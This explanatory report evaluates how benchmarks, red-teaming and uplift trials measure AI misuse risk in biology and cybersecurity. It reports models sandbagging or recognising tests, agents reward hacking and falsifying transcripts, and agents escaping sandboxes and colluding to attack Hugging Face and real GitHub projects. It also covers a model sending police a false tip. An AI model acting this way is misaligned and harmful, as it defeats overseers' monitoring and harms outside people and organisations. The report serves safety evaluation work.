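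Hong and colleagues ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates. Half of the participants studied biology or a related subject. They used harmless materials to work on five tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers gave no instructions beyond the goal, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models' safety filters were switched off.

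Of the 77 people with access to AI models, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 people without access (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models either cutting people's success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' ability. They estimated that using a model multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the effect is positive. They concluded that an effect above the upper limit is unlikely, but this applies only to the average task. In the cell-growing task, 55% of the control group succeeded, so no model could have multiplied the success rate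 by more than about 1.8. An average that includes tasks like this one could hide a much larger effect on one hard step.

The detailed results mostly favour the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with a model and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance, and those with a model succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so an early lead carries over to later steps. It does suggest that models help people get started. Someone who gets further in eight weeks may also be more likely to finish in sixteen, but nobody has tested that.

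### Expert teams

According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, uplift may depend on how much users already know, and experts may use AI to work in neighbouring disciplines. Anthropic's policy has two levels that match this difference in expertise. Anthropic describes a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and a CB-2 model as one that could do the work of experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. It put Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, at CB-1 but not CB-2.

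Anthropic's next model came out on 9 November. It again has a public version, Fable, and a less restricted one, Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Before the release, Anthropic had expert teams use Mythos 5.2 on two scientific projects, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare-earth elements. thezvi quotes the main results in a commentary on the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage project, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth project.

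If the teams used all 16 hours, or two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model made them about 7.5 times as fast. But the graders only estimated how long the work would take without the model, and the passages thezvi quotes mention no control group that would have shown this.

People often misjudge how much a model would help with a task, and may get even the direction of the effect wrong. Before the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. The actual figures were about 7% without and 5% with. During the trial, participants without models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with one became less convinced that it did.

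The graders' estimate also depends on what the teams handed in, because a longer or more ambitious report takes more time to reproduce, even if the team would have written much of it anyway. The participants' answers are about speed, but an attacker with three months to spare would not care much whether a job took two days or fifteen, unless the plan contained dozens of such jobs.

Graders' estimates are still useful when there are too few suitable experts to fill a control group. If the projects, graders and instructions stayed the same, the rise from 8.4 to 15 days is some evidence that Mythos 5.2 helped more than Opus 5.5 did, even if both figures are too high. Anthropic could calibrate the estimates by asking just one or two teams to do a project without the model. If such a team produced a comparable report in five days, the graders' estimate of 15 days would be three times the actual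 time, and Anthropic could discount their other estimates accordingly.

The grades for feasibility are better evidence than the estimates of time saved, because graders judge the finished work and don't have to imagine how long it would have taken without the model. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10. Anthropic also found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited literature that was only superficially relevant. These weaknesses make it less likely that the model could replace a rare expert. However, a feasibility grade is still an opinion about a written report, and Amazon's experts showed that such opinions can differ widely.

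### Cyberattacks

Few, if any, published randomized trials measure how much models help people attack computer systems. The nearest equivalent tests a defensive skill. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which people diagnose and repair security flaws in real software. Each participant repairs two programs by hand and two with a language model, with 30 minutes per program and web access throughout. For every program, some participants work by hand and others use the model.

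This design would suit a trial of attacks in a sandbox. Like Amazon's test of revisionist uplift, it compares people with themselves, but it gives them a new problem each time, so nobody benefits from a second look at the same work.

Developers may see less need for uplift trials in cybersecurity because a model can do much of the work itself, and agent benchmarks measure that directly. But these benchmarks can't measure what a mediocre attacker would achieve with a model.

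### Why the effect is smaller in the laboratory

The computer and laboratory trials in biology produced very different ratios:

| Task | Without models | With models | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Coding task in biology (same trial) | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Questions on human pathogens (same trial) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Long virology problem with the key paper supplied (same trial) | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |
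| Growing human cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| All three core laboratory tasks (same trial) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The age of the models can't explain the gap, because both trials used models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 series. Age may explain why the laboratory effect was small in absolute terms, though. Participants who asked for help assembling DNA often got wrong sequences and materials. They submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues expect newer models that specialise in biology to make fewer such errors, and warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. No laboratory trial of novices with a 2026 model seems to have been published, so the current size of the effect is unknown.

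Small samples are a better explanation, but they account for only part of the gap. The laboratory trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success, but it had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It would probably have detected an effect as large as the one on the computer tasks, where the odds ratio was over four.

A hard final step can also hide a model's benefit in earlier steps. Suppose 40% of people with a model and 20% of people without one complete the early steps of a project, and in each group one in ten of those people then completes the last step. The final success rates are 4% and 2%, so U is still 2. But a trial with 100 people in each group would produce, on average, four successes and two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

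Participants in both trials did not get as much from the models as they could have. On the computer tasks, the models did better alone than people did using them. In the laboratory, 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment might have been the most useful thing to upload. Better training might raise the laboratory figure. But participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, though people who are struggling may ask for more help, which would hide a benefit. Finding out whether training matters would require randomly assigning participants to different amounts of it.

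The explanation researchers give most often is tacit skill, know-how that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes it as a significant barrier for non-experts who use AI. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which makes sense if they needed to see how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like.

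The results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. Models helped most clearly with growing cells, which depends heavily on clean technique and a trained eye. Assembling DNA involves more analysis on a screen, but the models' mistakes held people back. Growing cells was also easier for the control group than the researchers had expected. Perhaps good videos teach more of this skill than specialists assume. Or the benefit may have been visible only on this task because enough people succeeded at it, in which case the comparison between tasks means little.

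On a computer task, a participant can paste in the model's answer, so the score partly measures the model's ability. Four fifths of assisted novices in the computer trial reported getting direct answers to key questions. In the laboratory, by contrast, a novice with a correct answer still has to carry out the physical work, and one with a wrong answer may lose a week before finding out.

Uplift also depends on what the control group already has. On the long virology problem, the researchers gave participants the scientific paper it was based on, and access to models no longer gave an advantage. This is only one comparison, and it is flawed because part of the instructions was accidentally left out. But it suggests that much of the uplift on other computer tasks came from finding the right information quickly. That would help an attacker less if a good guide were already easy to find.

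A single trial could distinguish between several of these explanations. Novices would answer written questions about a laboratory procedure and then carry it out. One group would use the internet, a second would also use a current model, and a third would use the same resources as the second after several days of coaching. If the coached group did better only on the written questions, a lack of tacit skill would be the likely obstacle. If it also did better in the laboratory, that would mean the trials so far have underestimated what a patient attacker could do.

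## What all these tests can miss

Coaching participants would help an uplift trial show what a patient attacker could do, but benchmarks and red-teaming can also understate what a model can do. All three kinds of test share four other weaknesses that larger samples and unleaked questions would not remove. The model may recognise the test, the released system may differ from the tested one, the harm that occurs may be one nobody planned for, and people may start using the model before the tests are run. In 2026 some tests also put real organisations at risk.

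### Ability that testers fail to draw out

A model's score on a long task depends partly on its harness, the software that gives it tools, tracks its work and lets it retry failed steps. It also depends on the budget, which testers usually count in tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on simulated networks, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget. On OpenAI's own simulated networks, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant parts available.

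Red-teaming results also depend on the tools testers use. AISI's experts built a custom harness for their universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and testers who only typed prompts by hand might have overestimated the safeguards. In uplift trials, people often get less from a model than it achieves alone, as Zhang and colleagues found.

More effort can also make a score too high, because a persistent model finds more ways to cheat. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long people take to do it. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring). Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

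A low score means little if the report doesn't give the budget or describe the harness. If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, the last one is only a lower bound on the model's ability. OpenAI recommends using the strongest setup a capable user would reasonably have, and considering the cost per success as well as the success rate. Suppose M completes a simulated attack in 2% of attempts, and each attempt costs $50. One success then costs $2,500 on average (50 ÷ 0.02), which many criminals could pay. Even thorough testers can't try the harnesses that people will invent after the release.

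### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. A model that expects a high score to lead to restrictions could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A model could also behave well only while it thinks somebody is checking.

Apollo Research, an independent evaluation group, tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when given reason to think that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task. However, its written reasoning showed moderate or strong signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested in 52% of these samples, versus 0% of the comparison samples. A model that suspects a check for sandbagging has a good reason not to sandbag, so the near-perfect scores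 are weaker evidence of how it would behave when it doesn't suspect a test.

The 52%, like the 67% for Sonnet 5.5 in Anthropic's Siren test, covers only what the model wrote down, and models don't always write down what influences them.

Researchers can weaken a model's belief that it is being tested and see how its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with transcripts from cyber tests in which its models had reached real companies' systems. It restarted Mythos 5 partway through the transcripts and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

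AISI and Anthropic studied another incident, in which Mythos 5 had targeted a real software project on GitHub. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Mythos 5 continued even after AISI repeatedly told it that its targets were real people with no connection to the test.

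A mistaken belief that everything was simulated therefore can't fully explain what Mythos 5 did. It is still unclear how far believing this explains the behaviour of newer models. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might be more careful with real systems. But a model that thinks it is being graded on its conduct might be less careful once the test is over. Awareness of being tested can raise or lower a behaviour score, so testers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

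A behaviour score is hard to interpret if the report omits how often the model mentioned being tested. Testers can run the same task with more and less realistic details and read the model's reasoning in both versions, but that reasoning can mislead them. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that no real systems were involved.

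### Changes between testing and use

A test result applies to a particular model with particular tools and safeguards. In October 2024, AISI listed changes after release that call for new tests. These included web search and other new tools, further training for a specialised field, and longer context windows, which let a model handle more text at once. It also listed new software for running agents and new ways around safeguards, which can come from outside the company.

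Longer runs and more copies also make rare failures more likely. Suppose M takes a seriously harmful action on average once every 1,000 hours of work. In 200 hours of tests, its team has an 82% chance of seeing no such action. A customer who runs 50 copies for a day uses 1,200 hours and has about a 70% chance of at least one harmful action.

This calculation assumes that the copies don't affect each other, which was not true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had intended them to work separately, but they found a way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the group did things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Tests of single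 agents could not have measured this cooperation.

The released system can also be safer than the tested one. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, all of which happened in tests without those filters.

A system card should give the model version, tools, run length and number of agents in each test. If it gives only the model's name, readers can't tell whether the results apply to the product. The developer should repeat the important tests after any major change. It could also limit customers to the run lengths and numbers of agents it has tested, and raise the limits as it tests more.

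### Harm outside the threat model

Most misuse tests are designed around an attacker who wants to cause harm. AISI's *Incident Report* on its own cyber tests warns that harm can also come from capable agents that exceed their authority while working for researchers or other privileged users. An uplift trial can't measure this danger, because there is no attacker whose performance could improve.

A much smaller case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, the model had been told to perform example tasks on random web pages. It found a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and sent the police a false tip about someone it claimed to have seen nearby. The police flagged the tip as spam. Tests of weapons knowledge or jailbreak resistance would not have predicted this,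 because the task was ordinary and nobody was trying to misuse the model.

Anthropic says its tests had never included a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the exercise's scope. It has since added one, but a test written after an incident mainly protects against a repeat of that incident, and Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

Readers can spot this weakness by checking whether every harm in a system card depends on a malicious user. Open-ended red-teaming and other developers' incident reports may reveal some of the missing harms. Anthropic began the review that uncovered its own cases only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

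### Tests that come after first use

OpenAI did not intend to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so tests tied to a public launch would not have covered it. Agents had begun leaving each other unauthorised messages during training in May, two months before the attack.

Outside assessments can be months out of date when they are published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November but covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thinks the models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that two further unreleased models finished training between August and October, and that staff were using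 Anthropic's most capable internal model in their work.

A system card that gives the date of public release but not the date employees first used the model is a warning sign. Developers can test a model before staff use it, and they can also give outsiders earlier access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR researchers the same access to internal systems that employees have, according to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026).

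The public may still see little of what outsiders find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, so its readers have to trust Anthropic's facts. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions.

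### When the test causes the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models on the cyber benchmark ExploitGym, with safeguards reduced to see what the models could do. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they were connected to an internal software service that had it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents misused this service to reach the internet and to leave messages for each other.

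OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams had noticed forbidden internet access and agents' messages in late May, but the people who responded to an outage of the service in early July did not know how significant these signs were. They rebuilt the service, unintentionally erasing the messages, and the cyber tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm.

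Afterwards, OpenAI quarantined the research model and delayed its most advanced training runs. It also began to isolate its sandboxes more strictly, restrict internet access and use much more computing power to monitor models' reasoning.

Anthropic's cases came from exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's network. The prompts said there was no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular. The prompts also didn't limit where the model could look, and one fictional company shared its name with a real website.

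Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within two days. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. The search had missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Until then, Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of test transcripts afterwards. It now uses a program that can block an escape attempt before the action runs. It also asks outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution and, before the real test begins, to have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision. Prompts should forbid internet use rather than state that there is no internet access, because that statement may turn out to be false.

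AISI had deliberately left internet access on, since a human attacker would have it, and had disabled the models' cyber filters. It was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour. In 10 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

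Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents reused material that an earlier agent had left online. AISI now requires a specific reason for internet access and is adding live monitoring and checks that its tasks are solvable.

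METR (2026), however, reported at the end of August that a first scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### What the scores had not shown

ExploitGym scores measure how many tasks a model solves, but much of the danger came from tasks that no model could solve. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. A benchmark score counts each of them as a failure and omits what the model did after it got stuck. AISI likewise found that faulty prompts had led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, although others broke the rules even when they had all the instructions they needed.

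The score could also have counted cheating as skill. Many agents found the right answers by cheating, but kept attacking because they believed the grader would check their methods. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check them, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which is a serious problem for testers who rely on transcripts to catch cheating.

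Wijk and colleagues (two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group) spent six days at OpenAI. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI describes attempts to look up solutions online as a main cause. The outside investigators think the agents were mostly trying to learn how the grader worked, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. OpenAI also describes agents reasoning about the grader, so the accounts overlap. But the difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the grader.

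The outside investigation did not cover the earlier events in training or OpenAI's response, so it can't confirm OpenAI's account of the signs the company missed. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say they noted every important redaction.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was somewhat encouraged that the newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real. By September, it had concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It also found that the newest model continued the attack in most replays, so it may have stopped by luck in the original incident. Anthropic acknowledged that its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, although it had reported milder forms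 in earlier system cards. METR agreed to investigate all four cases, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

Safer tests may be less informative. A sealed sandbox with strict rules protects outsiders, but it can also prevent testers from seeing what a model could do with internet access, and make it easier for the model to recognise that it is being tested. Simulating the outside world avoids part of this problem. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked simulated software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. No real supplier was at risk, but a simulation can't establish how often Astra would attack a real one.

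## Using benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift trials together

In this hypothetical example, Model M's developer now has three results. M scored 65% on biology questions on which scientists scored 50%. Specialists attacked its safeguards 300 times without success. Novices with M succeeded at a laboratory task twice as often as novices without it, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. Together, these results give a rough estimate of how much harm M could add and help the developer decide which further test is worth paying for, though no single result shows whether M is dangerous.

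### What each method can establish

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, compare the three methods as evidence for risk estimates that must be updated as new models appear. They consider red-teaming and uplift studies the most comprehensive, but each study is expensive, covers only one model and soon goes out of date. A benchmark costs little, and developers can run it on every new model until models reach the top score.

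| Method | What a reassuring result permits one to conclude | What a worrying result permits one to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | After serious elicitation, the model probably lacks an ability that the attack requires | The model may have the ability, but people may not be able to use it |
| Red-teaming | Testers with this much skill and time found no way through, so the success rate is probably below some limit | A failure exists and needs repair, but it may give an attacker little that a search engine doesn't |
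| Uplift trial | If the interval excludes any gain large enough to matter, people like the participants get little help with this task from this model | The model helps people with the proxy task, but the real attack may be harder |

A reassuring benchmark result is stronger evidence than a worrying one. Red-teaming gives stronger evidence when it finds a problem, because one successful attack proves that a failure exists, but 300 unsuccessful ones don't rule out a technique nobody tried. An uplift trial can provide convincing evidence that a model does or does not give uplift, but only if it has enough participants.

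### The order of testing

Benchmarks come first because they cost little and can make the other tests unnecessary. M's team tests the helpful-only version on tasks for each ability in the threat model. If M scored far below the level an attacker needs, even with more computing time and better tools, the team could stop testing for that threat. It could then miss a danger if M underperformed on purpose or if attackers don't need the ability after all. The team can skip the benchmark and assume M has the ability if M's predecessor had it and M is more capable in general. That assumption could lead to a false alarm, and the team would have no score to compare with those of later models.

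If M may have the ability, the team attacks its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, recommends testing both the underlying model and the whole system around it, since they behave differently. Attacks on safeguards are largely pointless if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers needed to run and retrain it, because attackers could then remove the safeguards and the team should assume that they will. Skipping open-ended red-teaming because a model is weak is harder to justify, since the team may miss failures that require little ability, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the police.

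An uplift trial is worth running if the benchmark and the red team can't rule out danger and the result could change what the developer does. M meets the first condition, because it outscored the scientists and 300 failed attacks don't prove that its safeguards will hold. If the developer intends to add the strictest safeguards whatever the trial finds, it can skip the trial and accept that some of those safeguards may be unnecessary. Skipping the trial because the red team found nothing is riskier, because if attackers later break the safeguards, the developer won't know how much the model is helping them. Even small laboratory trials can take months, as Romero-Severson and colleagues point out, so the developer has to start recruiting before the other results are in.

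Gupta and colleagues advise developers to keep early warning signs separate from confirmed findings. Amazon's model gave some expert-level instruction in all four weapons fields, but the company reported material uplift in only one. A developer that treated expert-level instruction as proof of uplift would have reported uplift in all four.

After a repair, the team retests M with old and new attacks and checks that it still answers harmless requests. If the repair changed only an outside filter, the team doesn't need to repeat the benchmark on the helpful-only model. Skipping the new attacks would save a few days, but the team could release a filter that detects only the wording in the red team's report.

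Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, continue this cycle after release. Their hypothetical developer keeps paying people to look for jailbreaks and commits to improving the safeguards, or restricting access, within a month of learning that the estimated risk will pass its limit. In their simulation, the attackers are novices who need a long time to do damage, so the risk doesn't pass the limit until three months after a universal jailbreak appears, and a month is fast enough. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this approach probably wouldn't work for an attack that takes a few days, and they leave that problem open.

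### A simple account of added harm

The results fit together in one formula:

added harm = attempts × access × (success with help − success without) × severity

Attempts is the number of people who try to cause the harm in a given period. Access is the chance that one of them gets the model's help despite the safeguards. The term in brackets is how much that help raises the person's chance of success, and severity is the average damage from a successful attempt.

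Red-teaming helps estimate the access term, and an uplift trial helps estimate the difference in brackets. A benchmark provides indirect evidence about success with help. A very low score suggests that the difference is close to zero, but a high score isn't enough to estimate its size. None of the three methods measures attempts or severity.

Suppose 100 people attempt M's laboratory task, and each tries up to 100 times to get past the safeguards. The red-team exercise put the chance that a person gets through at no more than 0.63, and the trial put the gain in success at 10 percentage points:

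100 × 0.63 × 0.10 ≈ 6

M would add about six successes to the ten that would have happened anyway. The trial's 95% interval for the gain was about −3 to 23 points, so the estimate ranges from no added successes to about 14. These successes are on a harmless proxy task, and the team can't multiply them by the damage from a real attack without assuming that the task and the attack are equally difficult.

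The figure of 0.63 is pessimistic because it assumes that each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the highest rate compatible with 300 independent failures. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of getting through in 100 attempts would be about 10%, and M would add only one success. A successful jailbreak may also yield only one useful answer, whereas the trial's participants could question M freely. But the estimate could also be too low, because the specialists may have tried only a few different ideas and attackers can share what works. If an attacker published a universal jailbreak, everyone's chance of access would rise to nearly 1, and M would add about ten successes.

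The access term belongs in the formula only if the trial ran without safeguards, as M's did. With safeguards on, some participants would have met refusals, and their lower success would already reflect the difficulty of getting help. If the team measured a gain of 6 points in such a trial and multiplied it by 0.63, it would count the safeguards twice and estimate about four added successes instead of six. Among published trials, Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial with the models' safety filters off, whereas Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on for their computer tasks.

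Clymer and colleagues handle access in a more realistic way, by measuring how much time the safeguards cost an attacker. Red-teamers work through a list of harmful requests while the developer records how long each one takes. Testers who would have lost their accounts keep them, but the developer adds the time an attacker would need to get a new one. Suppose an attacker has 300 hours and a 10% chance of success without a model. An unprotected model would raise that chance to 20%, or to 12% if the attacker had only 200 hours. If getting past the safeguards takes 100 hours, the attacker is left with 200, and the model adds 2 points instead of 10. This method gives safeguards credit for slowing people down even when they don't stop them. (The paper's printed equation for the risk without AI contains the success rate with AI, apparently by mistake.)

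Both calculations hold the number of attempts fixed, which may be their weakest assumption. Murray and colleagues point out that AI can attract less skilled attackers and let each one make more attempts. If M's availability raised the number of people attempting the task from 100 to 200, there would be about 33 successes instead of ten. Most of those 23 or so additional successes would come from the extra people rather than from each person's better chance of success.

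A real attack also has several steps, and small gains at each one can multiply. If a model raises the chance of completing each of five independent steps from 40% to 50%, the chance of completing all five rises from about 1% to 3%. In a trial of any single step, U would be only 1.25. Murray and colleagues therefore estimate each step separately, although the steps of a real project are rarely independent.

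Researchers have to rely on history and expert judgement to estimate how often attacks will be attempted and how severe they would be. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers an AI system that raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, causing 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. GovAI's web summary gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths. Dividing the deaths by the added probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic in the paper and 2 million in the summary. These estimates are fairly close given how little data there is, but they share a method, so their agreement doesn't show that either is accurate.

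The formula can also help the team choose its next test. Another 2,700 failed attacks, if they covered enough different ideas, would bring the total to 3,000 and lower the limit on access to about 10%, which would reduce the top of M's range from 14 added successes to about two. Running those attacks would probably cost less than a trial with several hundred people, but the team could not learn from any further testing of M whether there are ten attackers or a thousand.

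The subtraction in the formula doesn't suit every harm. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of bias, where whether a system is biased at all can matter more than whether it is worse than the alternatives. The formula also leaves out harm that a model causes without an attacker, as in the Hugging Face incident.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

A developer that releases a new version every few weeks can't run an uplift trial for each one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to predict uplift from benchmark scores, with a regression of this form:

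U ~ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the change in U associated with a one-point increase in that score. Researchers would estimate the βs from models that have both benchmark scores and trial results. They could then predict U for a new version from its scores, and run trials only as spot checks and on models whose predicted U exceeded a set threshold. Different harms would need different benchmarks, such as biology exams for biological risk and tests of exploit writing for cyber risk.

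There is currently far too little data to predict uplift from benchmark scores by regression. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of how much models help with harmful tasks. Only five report a ratio, and together they give nine ratios for about six models. With six models and six benchmarks, a regression could usually fit each model's average ratio exactly, even if the benchmarks had nothing to do with uplift. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten observations per coefficient, or 60 ratios for six benchmarks.

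The existing ratios are also inconsistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears to have three: 2.1 in its own system card, 1.5 in the card for Claude 4 and 1.32 in the card for Opus 4.5. The first two come from the same kind of task, drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon. A model's benchmark scores don't change between trials, so the regression can predict only one value for all three. The later trials by Hong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues don't solve this problem, because participants could use several models, so the results can't be matched to a single set of benchmark scores.

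Those two trials also show that uplift depends heavily on the task. With models of roughly the same generation, U was 5.4 on virology questions and 0.8 on the core laboratory tasks. Benchmark scores can't explain this difference because the models were so similar. The researchers would therefore need a separate regression for each type of task, with even less data in each.

The relationship between benchmark scores and U might not hold for a new kind of model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models scoring 40, 50 and 60 on a biology test had U values of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8. A straight line through these points predicts a U of 2.7 for a model that scores 90. The true value might be 5 if the new model can also watch a novice through a camera and correct mistakes, or it might stay at 1.8 if the remaining obstacle is manual skill and the model can't help with it. Results from the older models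 provide no evidence about which is more likely.

Vaccaro and colleagues intend the method mainly for minor versions, which are the most likely to follow the pattern of earlier models. With more data, such a prediction could be a good reason to run a trial, but it would be a much worse reason to cancel one, because the prediction is most likely to fail for an unusual model, and a missed danger would do the most damage there.

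Murray and colleagues doubt that anyone can calculate risk directly from a model's abilities, because too many other factors affect whether an ability leads to harm. They ask experts for estimates instead. An expert might judge how likely a criminal group would be to write a certain kind of malware if a given benchmark task were the hardest one its model could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and may revise them. This process is slow. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper, models ransomware attacks on smaller companies using ten uncertain factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert has to make 50 estimates.

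Unlike a regression, experts can take account of a new kind of model, but their forecasting record is poor. Before the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, forecasters expected models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no such effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts and skilled forecasters expected certain risky abilities around 2030, but models reached some of them within months of the survey. The median expert in that study also thought that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, safeguards and other measures could reduce the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic from 1.25% to 0.4%. That estimate is a judgement about safeguards in general, so it can't replace red-teaming a particular model's safeguards.

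### When the results disagree

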